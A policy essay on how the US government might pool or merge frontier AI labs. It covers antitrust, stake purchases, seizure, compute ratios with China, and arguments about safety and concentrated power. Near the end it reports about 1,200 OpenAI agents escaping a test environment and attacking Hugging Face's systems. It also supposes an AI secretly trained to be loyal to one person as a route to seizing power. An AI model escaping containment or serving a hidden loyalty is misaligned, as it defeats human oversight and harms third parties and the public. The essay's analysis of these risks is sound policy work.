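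Section 708 of the Act, which covers voluntary agreements, is the closest thing to an existing legal route to pooling. It lets the president bring competitors together for national defence and may shield them from antitrust liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The protection is narrow. The U.S. Code grants no antitrust immunity beyond what the section provides, and the Justice Department says the defence covers only developing or carrying out an approved agreement. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a further condition, that no plan with less effect on competition could achieve the same purpose.

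The government used this section twice in 2026. In April it moved to set up a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, covering everything from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel. In June it authorised agreements between munitions makers. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge, said this would let the companies "essentially collude", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026). CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that he had been working on the munitions agreement since about September 2025. It took about nine months to prepare even though the companies wanted to cooperate, which suggests that an agreement between AI labs would also take a while.

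Under such an agreement, the labs could lend one another chips, share the results of failed experiments and divide up work, while researchers stayed with their current employers. This resembles the type of merger considered earlier that would lose the least time, about three months. But any lab could refuse to join, and the leading lab would have the most to lose by sharing its methods.

A full merger would also have to satisfy the Clayton Act, which bars mergers that may substantially reduce competition. A friendly administration could decide not to sue, but state governments and private parties can also bring cases. Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm even for exemptions far narrower than a merger. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety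 Collaboration And Antitrust*. The attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman before approving a section 708 agreement. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared even a waiver for safety work would strengthen the largest developers.

### Buying the labs, or part of them

A government could avoid many legal fights by paying a price that the owners accept, but that would be very expensive. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). That is seven times the $122 billion that a budget on the Manhattan Project's scale would provide in a year. Buying only the chips would cost much less. At an assumed $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the 4.4 million that OpenAI's four main rivals used at the end of 2025 would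 cost about $110 billion, excluding buildings and power supplies.

Buying shares on the stock market would not give the government control of every lab. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Google's parent company, because their shares carry extra votes.

The ownership stakes that officials discussed in 2026 were much smaller. In July, OpenAI proposed that it and other leading developers each give the government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion in OpenAI's case. The aim was to share profits with the public, and Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026) says the model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

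Senator Bernie Sanders went further by proposing a one-time 50% tax that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay in stock, according to ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI* (2026). If the tax gave the government half of each of these three companies, it could press them to merge. At the end of 2025, the three together used twice as much compute as OpenAI alone, but they would still have needed their cloud suppliers' cooperation.

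A financial crisis could give the government control more cheaply. In 2008 it took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue. jhallard imagines a similar rescue of an AI lab that has promised tens of billions of dollars for compute and can no longer raise money. The government guarantees the lab's payments in exchange for board seats. In that scenario, the threat of government control causes the crisis, and the government ends up running a lab that has fallen behind.

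### Seizure with compensation

In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government had considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

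The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote this power for factories that make articles and materials, and courts might not count a data centre as a factory or a trained model as an article.

Congress could pass a new law to seize the labs, but the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay for private methods and weights as well as chips. The government could take possession before the courts settled the price. jhallard thinks a determined government would eventually find a legal way. The government might be able to repurpose an existing data centre within weeks, if the receiving lab could run it, whereas new chip orders take months or years.

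| Route | Chips | Researchers | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Rented ones, while the orders last | No | No, while the power remains in force |
| Allocation | Perhaps owned ones too | No | No, but courts might limit it |
| Voluntary agreement | Those that owners offer | Stay with their employers | No |
| Minority stake | None | None | Depends on how the government gets it |
| Purchase | All that the companies own | Those who stay | Congress has to provide the money |
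| Seizure | Those that the law covers | Those who stay | Almost certainly |

### What Washington has done so far

During 2026 the US government intervened in AI companies more than before, but it did not pool their resources. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government owned neither company. It does own nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but has no seat on the board (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Neither oversight nor a shareholding lets one lab use another's chips.

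On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It leaves the companies separate, and each is to monitor its models' capabilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the 308-word text has no deadlines or penalties, and that the companies already did most of what it calls for.

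Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). The group has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Ferguson is one of its three vice chairs and that it will consider whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches. At its first meeting it commissioned studies of cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* describes the group's job as working out what role the federal government should play. It could recommend a merger, but none of its reported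 tasks suggests that it will.

The November midterm elections changed control in Congress, so from January 2027 a law to merge the labs would need support from both parties. Some commentators want the state to go much further than either party's leaders do. The security expert Bruce Schneier called for nationalisation in August. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), whose subtitle offers the owners "$20 and bus fare". A court would not accept that as fair compensation. Ackerman wants to take power away from the owners, and a government could do that without merging the labs, by keeping them as separate public bodies.

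### If China merges too

China's developers also remain separate, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and others training competing models. Since 2022 the government has planned to build and connect eight national computing hubs. This could make later pooling easier, but many companies and public bodies share that capacity. Nobody has published reliable figures for how many chips each developer uses.

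An American merger multiplies the US leader's compute, and a Chinese one multiplies the Chinese leader's. The ratio between the two leaders therefore changes by

$$\frac{\text{US compute multiplier}}{\text{Chinese compute multiplier}}.$$

As an example, take 90% of the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, about 1.04 million H100-equivalents, and suppose that four developers shared it equally. Using the American estimates for the same date, the US leader's compute divided by the Chinese leader's would be:

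| | China stays divided | China merges |
|---|---|---|
| **US stays divided** | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| **US merges** | 23.5 | 5.9 |

Each government improves its own position by merging its labs, whatever the other does. But if both merge, the ratio falls slightly, from 6.7 to 5.9, and the United States has disrupted its labs without gaining on China. This result depends on how China's compute is divided. If one Chinese developer already had half of it, the ratio would start at 3.3 and rise to 5.9 after both mergers. The United States would gain in that case because its labs were more evenly matched than China's.

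Timing could matter as much as the final ratio. If China took a year longer to merge its own labs, the American project would have more than twenty times the compute of any Chinese developer during that year. That lead might be decisive if AI were already doing most of the research. But China might merge its labs faster than the United States, since its government faces fewer legal obstacles.

A merger that widened the gap in compute might add less to the American lead in capability than the table suggests. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months despite the large American advantage in chips, partly because Chinese developers can learn from published methods and from the American models.

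### Allies and customers

American allies would have reason to worry even if they never expected to build AGI themselves. The June order to Anthropic cut foreign users off from its best models until the government lifted it on 30 June. With a single national project, one such decision could cut allies off from every leading American model. They could instead buy Chinese open models, which Avcioglu describes as nearly as capable as some leading American systems and much cheaper.

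Some allies also have leverage. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. Britain could review a transfer of London-based DeepMind under a 2021 law that lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies for security reasons. Offering these countries a share in the project might win their support, but more governments would then have a say in every decision about who gets the chips.

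### Would a bigger lead make AI safer?

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson examine the argument that a merged project would reduce the chance of losing control of the AI. With a longer lead over China, the project could slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when they think safety work is most valuable.

This argument can fail at several points. Bureaucracy could cancel the gain, and China might speed up in response or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. Even if the lead grew, the project's leaders might not use it to slow down. A government that justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop just when its project was ahead.

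Competition between American labs pushes them to release models sooner, but it also gives them reasons to examine one another's systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could probably limit the harms of this competition without a merger. A merger would not end competition entirely, because teams within the project would still compete for chips and influence.

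They are also unsure whether a merger would improve security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could get the government's best defences, but it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps earlier. A very large project might even have more staff and buildings to protect than several normal labs. They suspect that better security would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

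A merger that adds little speed could easily backfire if it makes theft more likely. As an invented example, suppose a merger raised the American lead from 7 months to 13, and that stealing the latest model would cut either lead to 2 months. If separate labs face a 30% chance of theft, their expected lead is 5.5 months. The merged project has a longer expected lead unless its own chance of theft is above 68%. If the merger added only one month instead of six, a 42% chance would cancel the gain.

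### Who would control it?

Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Today, if a lab mistreats its customers or hides a dangerous fault, its rivals have the expertise to notice and a commercial reason to say so. Competition also forces labs to sell their best models fairly soon, at prices many people can afford. A single project could keep its best AI for itself and the government.

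In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent power. Someone might secretly train the AI to be loyal to one person, and few outsiders would have the knowledge or access to find out. The project would also work closely with the president, which would combine two centres of power that could otherwise check each other.

Hadshar and Davidson consider several safeguards. The government could let private companies adapt and sell the project's models, publish its risk assessments, and ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules. A national project would share its technology only as long as its rules required, because it wouldn't lose business by withholding it, as a company would.

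They also deny that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could stop one developer from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

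Hadshar and Davidson are tentative about their conclusion and say that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other. They say they could be wrong if separate labs are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to restrain those labs, or if China lacks the compute to respond. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more risk of concentrated power in return for more control over the pace of AI development.

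### The strongest case for one project

Since Hadshar and Davidson wrote, events in 2026 have strengthened the argument that a merger would help control the pace of AI development. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. But the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, so a lab that paused alone for two months would probably fall behind.

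The labs might not be able to stop together either. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If the court saw restricting output as the agreement's only purpose, it would probably refuse to consider the safety reasons. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

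A single project would not have this problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot illegally conspire with each other. One management could stop a training run in every data centre on the same day without needing competitors' trust. It could also put the best models behind one set of government-grade defences, and foreign governments would have one organisation to negotiate with. These benefits would remain even if China also merged its labs and the American lead did not grow.

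Less drastic measures could achieve some of the benefits of a merger. Congress could protect agreements to slow down, or the president could try to arrange one under section 708. Amodei's first proposal, placing independent evaluators inside each lab, needs no agreement between competitors, and Anthropic has already committed to it. A merger would make a slowdown much easier to carry out, but it would leave the decision to the people in charge of the project. A law could require them to pause at certain levels of capability, though by then many of the experts best able to tell whether they had complied would be working for them.
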